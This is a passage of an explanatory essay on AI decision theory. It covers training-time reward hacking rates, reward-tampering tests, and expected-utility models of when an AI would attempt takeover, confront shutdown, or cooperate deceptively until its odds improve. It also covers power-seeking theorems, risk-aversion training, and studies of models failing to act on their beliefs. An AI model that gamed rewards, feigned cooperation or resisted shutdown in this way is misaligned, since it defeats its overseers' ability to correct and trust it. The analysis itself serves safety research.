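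Anthropic also measured cheating during training, such as looking for hidden tests or reference solutions. Mythos 5.1 obtained reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, though measured on a partly different set of tasks. The monitor flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes across the models compared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Most attempts therefore probably earned no reward, and a model that predicted its reward well would have little reason to make so many unless they had no downside.

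None of these studies found a model taking control of its reward in the way Bengio and colleagues describe. In the closest test, a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence that frontier models are already capable of weak forms of tampering, while Turner takes the low rate as evidence that they have little tendency to do it.

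Turner has said he would be proved wrong by a system that, after ordinary training, chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. It would have to do this more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of task, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that breaks a promise because it expects a better score would not meet this test, since it doesn't try to change how it is scored.

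## When the best outcome is a poor gamble

Suppose an AI system could achieve far more of its goal if it controlled most of the world's resources. Many people infer that it will try to take over once it can. The premise is about the outcome of a successful takeover, but the AI can only choose whether to make an attempt, which might fail. Jill faced a similar choice, because each risky drug could turn out much better or much worse than the safe one.

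### How likely success must be

Let p be the probability that an attempt would succeed. An attempt has a higher expected utility than the best peaceful alternative when

p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(peace)

Subtracting U(failure) from both sides and dividing by U(success) − U(failure) gives the threshold:

p > (U(peace) − U(failure)) / (U(success) − U(failure))

Suppose an attempt would give the agent 100 units of resources if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, while cooperating with people would give it 20. If the agent's utility equals its resources, the attempt is the better choice when the chance of success is above 20/100, or 0.2. If its utility is the square root of its resources, that threshold rises to √20/√100, or about 0.45. At a 30% chance of success, the first agent makes the attempt, which has an expected utility of 30, compared with 20 for cooperating. The second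 agent cooperates, because the attempt has an expected utility of only 3, compared with 4.47 for cooperating.

The square-root agent still maximises a fixed utility. Each extra unit of resources adds less to its utility than the one before, which economists call risk aversion in resources. Both agents rank the three outcomes in the same order, and each carries out the plan with the highest expected utility. An observer who knows only that both agents like takeover most cannot predict what either will do.

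The threshold also depends on the value the agent assigns to failure. If the linear agent valued failure at −20, perhaps because its developers would retrain it to work against its goal, its threshold would rise from 0.2 to about 0.33.

### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for another kind of caution. In her theory, an agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, beyond what their utilities and probabilities imply. With two possible outcomes, the gamble's value is

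U(worse) + r(p) × (U(better) − U(worse))

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 40% chance of the better outcome counts as only 16%.

An agent with r(p) = p² whose utility equals its resources attempts a takeover only if 100p² is more than 20, so its threshold is about 0.45, the same as the square-root agent's. At p = 0.4, it cooperates even though the attempt has an expected utility of 40 and cooperating has 20. It knowingly turns down the plan with the highest expected utility, so it is not a maximiser.

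Another example distinguishes the two kinds of caution. Before a coin toss, each agent must decide whether to cooperate or attempt a takeover with a 40% chance of success. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 100 whatever it decided. If it lands tails, the agent gets the result of its decision.

| Agent | Cooperate, no coin | Attempt, no coin | Cooperate, with coin | Attempt, with coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
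| Square-root utility | 4.47 | 4 | 7.24 | 7 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 20 | 16 | 40 | 49 |

The square-root agent cooperates in both cases. The risk-weighted agent cooperates without the coin but chooses the attempt with it, although the coin only adds the same chance of 100 to both options. This switch violates the independence axiom. If the agent could reconsider after seeing tails, it would go back to cooperating, so it would not carry out the plan it had chosen.

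### Waiting for better odds

Cooperating now does not commit an agent to cooperating forever. Suppose the square-root agent has a 40% chance of success today, which is below its threshold. In a year its chance would be 80%, but there is a 10% risk that its developers will discover its intentions first and leave it with nothing. Waiting and then attempting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2

compared with 4.47 for cooperating permanently and 4 for an attempt today. The agent therefore cooperates this year as part of a plan to take over next year. It would still choose this plan as long as it had more than a 56% chance of getting through the year undetected.

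An observer who sees a year of good behaviour cannot tell this agent from one that will always prefer cooperation. Conversely, if the agent's chance of success is 50% today and will soon fall to 10% because its developers are improving their monitoring, it should act now. The value of the peaceful alternative in the formula must therefore include that of any later attempt.

### Carlsmith's analysis of the incentives

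Carlsmith divides the conditions for a takeover attempt into three groups, the first two of which concern agency and motivation. For agency, the AI must choose its actions by planning, consider a plan that involves seizing power, and follow that plan through. For motivation, it must care about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a programming task might benefit from more computing power but have no time to steal any.

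The third group concerns incentives. Carlsmith compares the AI's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue option and identifies four attitudes that matter alongside the chance of success. He illustrates them with an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name.

| Carlsmith's term | What it measures | The employee |
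|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the best non-rogue option is | How much she likes her job and salary |
| Ambition | How much the agent values the power it would gain | How much she wants $10 million in hiding |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do | How unwilling she is to lie and steal |
| Failure aversion | How much it dislikes a failed attempt | How much she fears getting caught |

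Each attitude changes a number in the formula. If the linear agent's dislike of lying and stealing takes 30 off the value of success, its threshold rises from 0.2 to 20/70, or about 0.29. If the dislike takes off more than 80, the agent will not try even when success is certain.

The takeover being weighed also has to be one the agent could actually achieve. In the related essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that someone might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom but not want one they could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If war left the linear agent with 50 units instead of 100, its threshold would double to 0.4.

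An agent may also have other goals. The essay describes someone who wants to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them keep checking the paperclip, but it would keep them away from home for a month. They would probably stay at home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the first two groups of conditions, or come close, because useful assistants need to plan and follow through. He is much less sure that the incentives will favour takeover.

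### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These calculations depend on the agent's utilities, and an observer may have no idea what a future AI will want. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove that agents with most possible goals would seek power. Tarsney defines power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He then considers a maximiser whose utilities are drawn at random without favouring any outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, this agent is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. It will also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it, though how much depends on its utilities.

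In practice, one set of options rarely contains another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of such agents in general. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can give one outcome of its choice a probability of 3/12, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible (worth 0) and the rest fine (worth 1) has an expected utility of 1 in A and 11/12 in B. An agent that wants only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/9 in A and 1/4 in B. Which position attracts more agents therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

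This problem mostly disappears if the agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most maximisers, unless they can already expect to do very well peacefully or seeking power has very serious drawbacks. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope to come close to absolute power, he thinks the theorems may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

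He leaves open how often a random agent would make an attempt that had only a limited chance of success. The answer depends heavily on how bad failure is. Suppose success is worth 1 and the value of cooperating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the value of failure is drawn in the same way, 55% of agents would make an attempt with a 10% chance of success. If failure is always the worst outcome, worth 0, only 10% would.

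Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that power would help most agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Worries about catastrophe depend on an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

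Thorstad argues that the theorems usually prove something weaker than this strong claim. For example, theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The theorems also assume little about the people who design AI systems, who do not pick goals at random. Some of the threats described have simple technical fixes. Thorstad also complains that the theorems model agents as simple reward learners with no grasp of morality, even though these agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity.

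A system could understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that someone might argue this, but says the theorems don't provide that argument. Tarsney says he has given no argument that real AI systems will have goals resembling random ones. The criticisms therefore weaken the theorems as evidence about real systems, but do not show that those systems would be safe.

### A model of confrontation and shutdown

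Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of reward per step until people shut it down. The chance of shutdown at each step is q, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. If the AI always cooperates, its expected reward is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

If it confronts people at the start, it pays a one-time cost C and then earns reward forever with no risk of shutdown, starting at the next step:

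γ / (1 − γ) − C

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so it confronts if C is below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it confronts only if C is below about 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance, it cooperates even if confronting carries no penalty (C = 0), because it discounts later rewards too heavily.

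Saklakov concludes that a capable AI with long-term goals will confront people unless its values or outside controls prevent it. However, he assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If confrontation can fail, and failure ends all reward, a patient AI needs a fairly high chance of success for confrontation to be the better choice. The table uses γ = 0.99 and C = 1.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
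|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 93% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 52% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10% |

The more readily people shut the AI down, the less it has to lose by confronting them. Saklakov also analyses the choice as a game in which people know the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, their best move is to shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. But he treats q as fixed when he works out the AI's incentives. If people could credibly promise to shut the AI down less often, it might do better by cooperating, though they would then have less power to correct it.

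Saklakov also assumes that the AI's odds never improve, so it should confront people at once or not at all. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting reduced the downsides of confrontation or made it more likely to succeed.

### Near-certain success and worthless peace

One reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would hardly be gambling. Nick Bostrom and others have imagined an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it dominate the world completely. If an attempt has a 99% chance of success, its expected utility for the square-root agent is 9.9, compared with 4.47 for cooperating, so the agent's caution about resources no longer stops it from trying.

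Carlsmith points out that such an AI would not need to be very ambitious. It would hardly need to worry about failure, and with many routes to power it could probably find one that its inhibitions allowed. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might mislead people in a way that did not count as lying by its own definition. Bostrom describes an AI that takes over the world to make sure that it has made at least one paperclip. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of this example shows how little effort and risk Bostrom imagines takeover would involve.

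The other reply is that cooperating may be worth almost nothing to the AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips. If it openly pursued that goal, its developers would soon modify it or shut it down, so it would have little to lose by rebelling. If cooperating brought 1 unit instead of 20, the linear agent's threshold would fall to 1% and the square-root agent's to 10%.

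Both replies depend on particular numbers, so they support predicting an attempt to rebel only for systems those numbers describe. The AI must also estimate its own chance of success, and if it ignores the optimizer's curse, it might rebel even when its true chance is below the threshold.

### Paying a cautious AI to cooperate

Developers could raise the value of peace by paying AIs to cooperate. But if an AI's utility rises in proportion to its resources and it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with a utility function such as

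U(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the value of expected future payments.

This utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. A 50% chance of the universe is therefore worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. Spread over time, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day.

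A CARA agent treats a given gamble the same way however rich it is, but paying the square-root agent could make it more willing to gamble. If the square-root agent started with 1,000 units and kept them whatever happened, its threshold would fall from 0.45 to 0.20.

A CARA agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the standard money pumps do not work on it. Forethought sees no obvious reason why such an agent would, on reflection, give up its preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, even though that preference may seem foolish.

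But however large the payment, the offer can never be worth more to the AI than the probability of being paid, so if the AI has a 99% chance of taking over and a 95% chance of being paid, no sum will persuade it. Forethought therefore argues that developers should make deals with earlier, less powerful systems and use their help to align the later ones.

More risk aversion is not always better. Suppose the AI can choose between a 51% chance of earning $394 by cooperating and a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. With the utility function above, it cooperates. If the 0.01 were 0.1, the AI would be more risk averse and would steal. Forethought warns that an AI with this kind of risk aversion that cares directly about human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of an even worse future. It therefore advises against combining such risk aversion with a goal of unconstrained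 welfare maximisation.

### How cautious language models are

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured how language models choose between gambles and sure amounts. In one test, a model chose between a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens and nothing. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the sure amount that the model valued as much as the gamble. The estimates were 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's average value is 10 tokens, but the researchers count 9.49 as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose one whole token at a time.

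The researchers think newer models increasingly calculate the expected number of tokens and choose accordingly. One piece of evidence is that older models came closer to risk neutrality when asked to write out their reasoning.

But a model that is neutral about small gambles may be cautious about large ones. In another test, the gamble paid either 50% more or 50% less than its average, with equal probability. The table shows how far below that average the sure amount could fall before the model preferred the gamble.

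| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the higher stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would therefore accept a sure $7.6 million instead of a gamble between $5 million and $15 million. An agent with the CARA utility function above would settle for just over $5 million, so these models are much less cautious than Forethought would like. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

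Some models also value the gamble differently depending on who benefits. Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a person. The way the choices are presented also affects some models. Claude Opus 5's valuation shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the choices appeared together or separately, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's did not change.

The gambles were hypothetical and always had even odds, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat a small chance of an enormous gain. Mikaelson and colleagues also did not separate caution about risk from the diminishing value of money, so a model that takes the sure amount could be a maximiser like the square-root agent or could weight risks as Buchak allows.

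### Whether trained caution would carry over

Researchers can change these attitudes by training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that models learned to choose according to six different utility functions, and that training on preferred and rejected answers usually worked better than imitating examples. But developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on smaller choices and hope that its caution carries over to larger ones.

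Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using the CARA utility function above. Before and after training, they asked it to imagine choosing between a likely modest payment for cooperating and a less likely but astronomical prize for rebelling. The model cooperated about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training on worked examples. Caution learned from small gambles therefore had a large but incomplete effect on its choices at imaginary high stakes.

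Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a cautious character instead. They wrote short first-person descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put them in the prompt of one copy of a model. They trained a second copy, without the description in its prompt, to imitate the first on open-ended questions about uncertain decisions. The main test used menus of options with numerical probabilities, a format that did not appear in the training questions.

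Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the test, for example by requiring the model to act through a software tool or by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". On these versions, the best character-trained copies of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for copies trained directly on the original test format. But the researchers picked the best of twelve character descriptions for each model, which may exaggerate the advantage. On two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better. The larger character-trained Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a gamble just worth taking.

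As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer an immediate reward to a larger one later. In Saklakov's model, an AI that cares less about the future has less reason to confront people, but it would also be less useful for long projects.

An AI can choose as intended on small gambles and still have the wrong utility function, because very different utility functions can lead to the same choices there. Suppose training produces an AI with the intended CARA utility plus one billionth of a unit for every dollar. The extra term adds only 0.0001 units for a prize of $100,000, so it would hardly ever change a choice in a test. But for a takeover worth $1 quadrillion, it adds a million units, so the AI would prefer even a one-in-a-million chance of takeover to a 51% chance of $394.

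Forethought suggests training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. Those tests would catch larger departures from the intended function, but not this one. Forethought hopes that because the CARA formula is simple, AIs will be more likely to learn it and apply it at any scale. It acknowledges that an AI that already wanted vast resources and understood the purpose of the training could give cautious answers until it had a real chance to take over.

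## How far present AI agents act on what they know

To test whether a language model acts on what it knows, researchers usually give it an aim in the prompt and pick a task for which they can calculate a good action. They then compare the model's choices with the beliefs it writes down or beliefs they decode from its internal activity. In studies from April 2025 to October 2026, models often chose worse actions than those beliefs supported, though a failure to act on them may not explain the whole shortfall.

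### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's open model Gemma 2 27B a set of buttons to press. Each button paid a random reward around its own fixed average, like the slot machines discussed earlier, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much as it could. The researchers told it to follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a standard method for such problems. The rule gives each button the score

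average reward so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons the agent has rarely tried and infinite for those it has never tried, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

The model wrote out the scores before each press, and in 87% of cases it correctly identified the button with the highest score. But when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the "greedy" action, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the latter figure at 64%.) Researchers call this failure to act on knowledge the knowing-doing gap.

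In one example, the model had pressed a green button seven times and a blue one four times. It got some of the arithmetic wrong, but it correctly gave every untried button an infinite score, or upper confidence bound (UCB). It then pressed green again, because "green's current UCB is high enough to warrant another try".

The experiment shows that the model broke a rule it had just applied correctly in writing. It is weaker evidence that the model failed to maximise its reward, because UCB is not always the best way to do that. In a short game, trying every button leaves fewer presses for the good ones. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the two larger versions of Gemma 2 lost less reward than UCB did, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the game being short.

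In games where the models chose freely, they explored too little. With ten buttons, the largest version tried only 65% of them on average. When it had to try every button once at the start, it nearly matched UCB, so it could use information well once it had it. After training on worked examples of UCB, the smallest version did about as well as UCB. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is far behind the leading models of late 2026, so we can infer little about them from the size of the gap in this test.

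### Comparing an agent with its own best work

A model may fall short of an outside standard because it lacks the necessary ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare each model with what its own abilities allow. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (full-use performance − random performance)

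Random performance is the average result of acting at random. Full-use performance is what the agent would achieve if it fully used its abilities relevant to the task. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can learn their heights only by measuring them, with a typical error of 10%. It may repeat the measurements any number of times. For a block 7.5 cm high, averaging nine readings reduces the typical error from 0.75 cm to 0.25 cm.

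To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers gave it the separate task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that look tallest. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 17.4 cm and the model's real towers 17.1 cm, its goal-directedness would be

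(17.1 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) ≈ 0.88

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o) and two Claude models (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). Most of them did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer height measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when measuring was its only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more.

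Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the measure captures something stable about them. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the length of the conversation does not explain most of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

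A low score can mean that the model did not fully pursue its goal, or that it had another goal as well. Suppose that measuring each of five blocks nine times instead of once would raise the tower's expected height by 0.3 cm. A model whose utility depends only on height should take the 40 extra measurements. But if training has also given it a preference for short answers, and each measurement lowers its utility as much as losing 0.01 cm of height, the extra measurements would be equivalent to losing 0.4 cm, and it would maximise its utility by stopping early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that models may have such background goals, and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Still, anyone who predicted this model's behaviour from that goal alone would expect more measurements than it takes.

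A high score is not conclusive either, because if a model is also careless when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. Newer models have replaced all eight. The two that did best were among the newest at the time, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better on tasks this simple. The researchers tried reasoning models too, but these often invented the results of their actions, which made systematic testing difficult.

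### Noticing a problem and still losing money

In the block tasks, the model is told what it needs to find out, but in many jobs an agent must also notice that circumstances have changed. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had models run the ordering desk of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks, with instructions to minimise total cost. Each week the model read a report, placed an order and explained its reasons. Six hidden factors affected costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The model saw only signs of these factors, such as how long ships were waiting for a berth, and some signs were misleading.

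Keeping an unneeded unit for a week cost $1, and being one unit short cost $20. Leaving shipping aside, an extra unit was worth keeping if the chance of needing it that week was above 1/21, or about 5%.

Deb and Krishnan compared the models with two other policies. A simple rule ignored all the signs and topped up the stock to a fixed level. A Bayesian policy used the same weekly reports as the models to update its probabilities for the six hidden factors. It then simulated about 200 possible futures and took the cheapest action from a short menu. The skill score places the model between the two:

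skill = (simple rule's cost − model's cost) / (simple rule's cost − Bayesian policy's cost)

In one scenario, spending was $9,101 under the simple rule, $6,932 under the Bayesian policy and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude saved $562 relative to the simple rule, and the Bayesian policy saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score below 0 means that the agent spent more than it would have under the simple rule.

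In runs completed in July 2026, four models each played 50 scenarios once. Another language model recorded which problems their weekly explanations mentioned.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill score | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

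The models detected problems about equally well, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. They also made opposite mistakes. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the port congestion but later stopped ordering by sea while its shelves were empty, because it treated 104 delayed units in transit as ample cover. It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered another 80 units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

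Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly in acting, not in judging the situation, but their evidence only partly supports this. A model got credit for detecting a problem if it named the factor concerned in any week from the problem's start onwards, even long after the problem had ended. It did not need a good estimate of how long the problem would last, although the right order depends on that. The Bayesian policy knew the true probabilities, such as the 85% chance that port congestion would continue for another week, whereas the models had only a verbal description. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from poor or missing estimates.

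The detection rate also does not count false alarms. A model that named all six problems every week would detect each one immediately, but it would waste money if it acted on those diagnoses. The two models with the lowest skill scores were also the quickest to name problems, which is consistent with over-diagnosis. Deb and Krishnan rule out over-diagnosis as the cause of most of Claude Sonnet 5's air-freight spending in its nine worst scenarios, because about nine in ten air orders coincided with a real disruption. They did not check this for Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

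Shortages are another imperfect sign of failure to act. The models ran short in 24% to 34% of the weeks in which they correctly named a problem, compared with 11% to 19% of the weeks in which they missed one. This is probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to deal with.

These four models are newer than those in the other studies, though they too are behind the leading systems of late 2026. Scores can exceed 1. In 33 of 196 scored runs, a model did better than the Bayesian policy, partly because any policy can be lucky in a particular scenario.

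### Acting against belief and lacking information

If researchers knew an agent's probabilities and utilities, they could calculate how much it lost by choosing badly and how much by lacking information. In Jill's choice between three drugs, the safe drug has an expected utility of 75 and drug X has 0, while knowing which drug was the cure would guarantee her 100. If she prescribed X, her expected utility would be 100 lower than with full knowledge. She would lose 75 by acting against her own beliefs and 25 by lacking information. If she prescribed the safe drug, she would lose only the 25.

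In general, the total expected regret Δ is the sum of two parts:

Δ = R + I

R = expected utility of the best action given the agent's beliefs − expected utility of the action it takes

I = expected utility if it knew the true situation before acting − expected utility of the best action given its beliefs

An agent that maximises expected utility has an R of 0, however large I is.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated both parts for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time across a 9-by-9 text map, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to decode the model's beliefs about its location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred its utilities from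 its moves. The table gives averages over 3,194 decisions, comparing moves the model had to make immediately with those it made after reasoning.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Loss from acting against belief (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from lacking information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs much better, and R fell by about 43%. But the decoded beliefs became vaguer, which raised I, so the total fell by only about 15%. R also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, when the researchers counted only decisions for which every probe was right both before and after reasoning.

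The map showed exactly where the model was, so unlike Jill, it did not lack evidence. The uncertainty must lie in how the model represents the map or in the probes. In situations the probes had not seen during training, they picked the right square 35% of the time before the model reasoned and 13% of the time afterwards. The model could often give information that the probes did not detect. In three cases it tried to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But a separate question may bring out information that the model did not use when it chose its move.

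A more serious weakness is that Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's utilities in a way that assumes it tends to choose what it values, which is part of what a test of maximising would need to establish. They assumed that the model chose each move with a probability proportional to e^(utility of the resulting situation), which is the formula for Ortega and colleagues' bounded agent when all moves start out equally likely. They looked for the utilities that made the observed moves most probable.

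In situations left out of the fitting, the fitted utilities correctly predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25% right. The high R before reasoning could therefore mean that the model acted against its utilities, or that the researchers had not found its utilities. They fitted the utilities separately for moves before and after reasoning, so the R values for the two conditions may not be on quite the same scale.

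Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model on similar maps and found behaviour that fits several utilities. When the map contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Its moves alone do not show whether it valued keys for their own sake, misjudged the route to the goal or fetched the key out of habit. Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent that consistently fails to reach a goal may simply lack the ability.

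Okcu and colleagues also tested how far the model's written reasoning controlled its moves. They interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had previously given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases. The model's reasoning therefore influences its moves, but so does a false conclusion inserted by someone else, which an ideal agent would have checked against the map.

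### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

Repeating a task many times provides a different kind of evidence. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, while an agent that acts erratically should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

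Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The table shows one version of this calculation, based on squared differences, for a multiple-choice question that a model answers many times.

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
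|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 50% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The third model is the most accurate and the most predictable of those that ever get the answer right, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence describes only a model's errors, not its behaviour as a whole.

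Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

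The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that systems which optimise a fixed quantity are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so we should not expect an AI to be one unless considerable effort goes into making it one. This second argument has limited force because developers do not pick systems at random.

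Critics objected soon after *The Hot Mess of AI* appeared. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, complains that the technical meaning of "incoherence" gets mixed up with the everyday one, and argues that the experiments would not justify conclusions about future alignment problems whatever their results. An earlier summary of the paper used "incoherence", while the later text uses "error-incoherence", which is less likely to mislead.

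*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle that paper's conclusion. The main comparison groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so difficulty could explain why the errors on them are less consistent. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual still had less consistent errors, although their accuracy was about the same. But reasoning may run long because the model is already confused, so this does not show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency.

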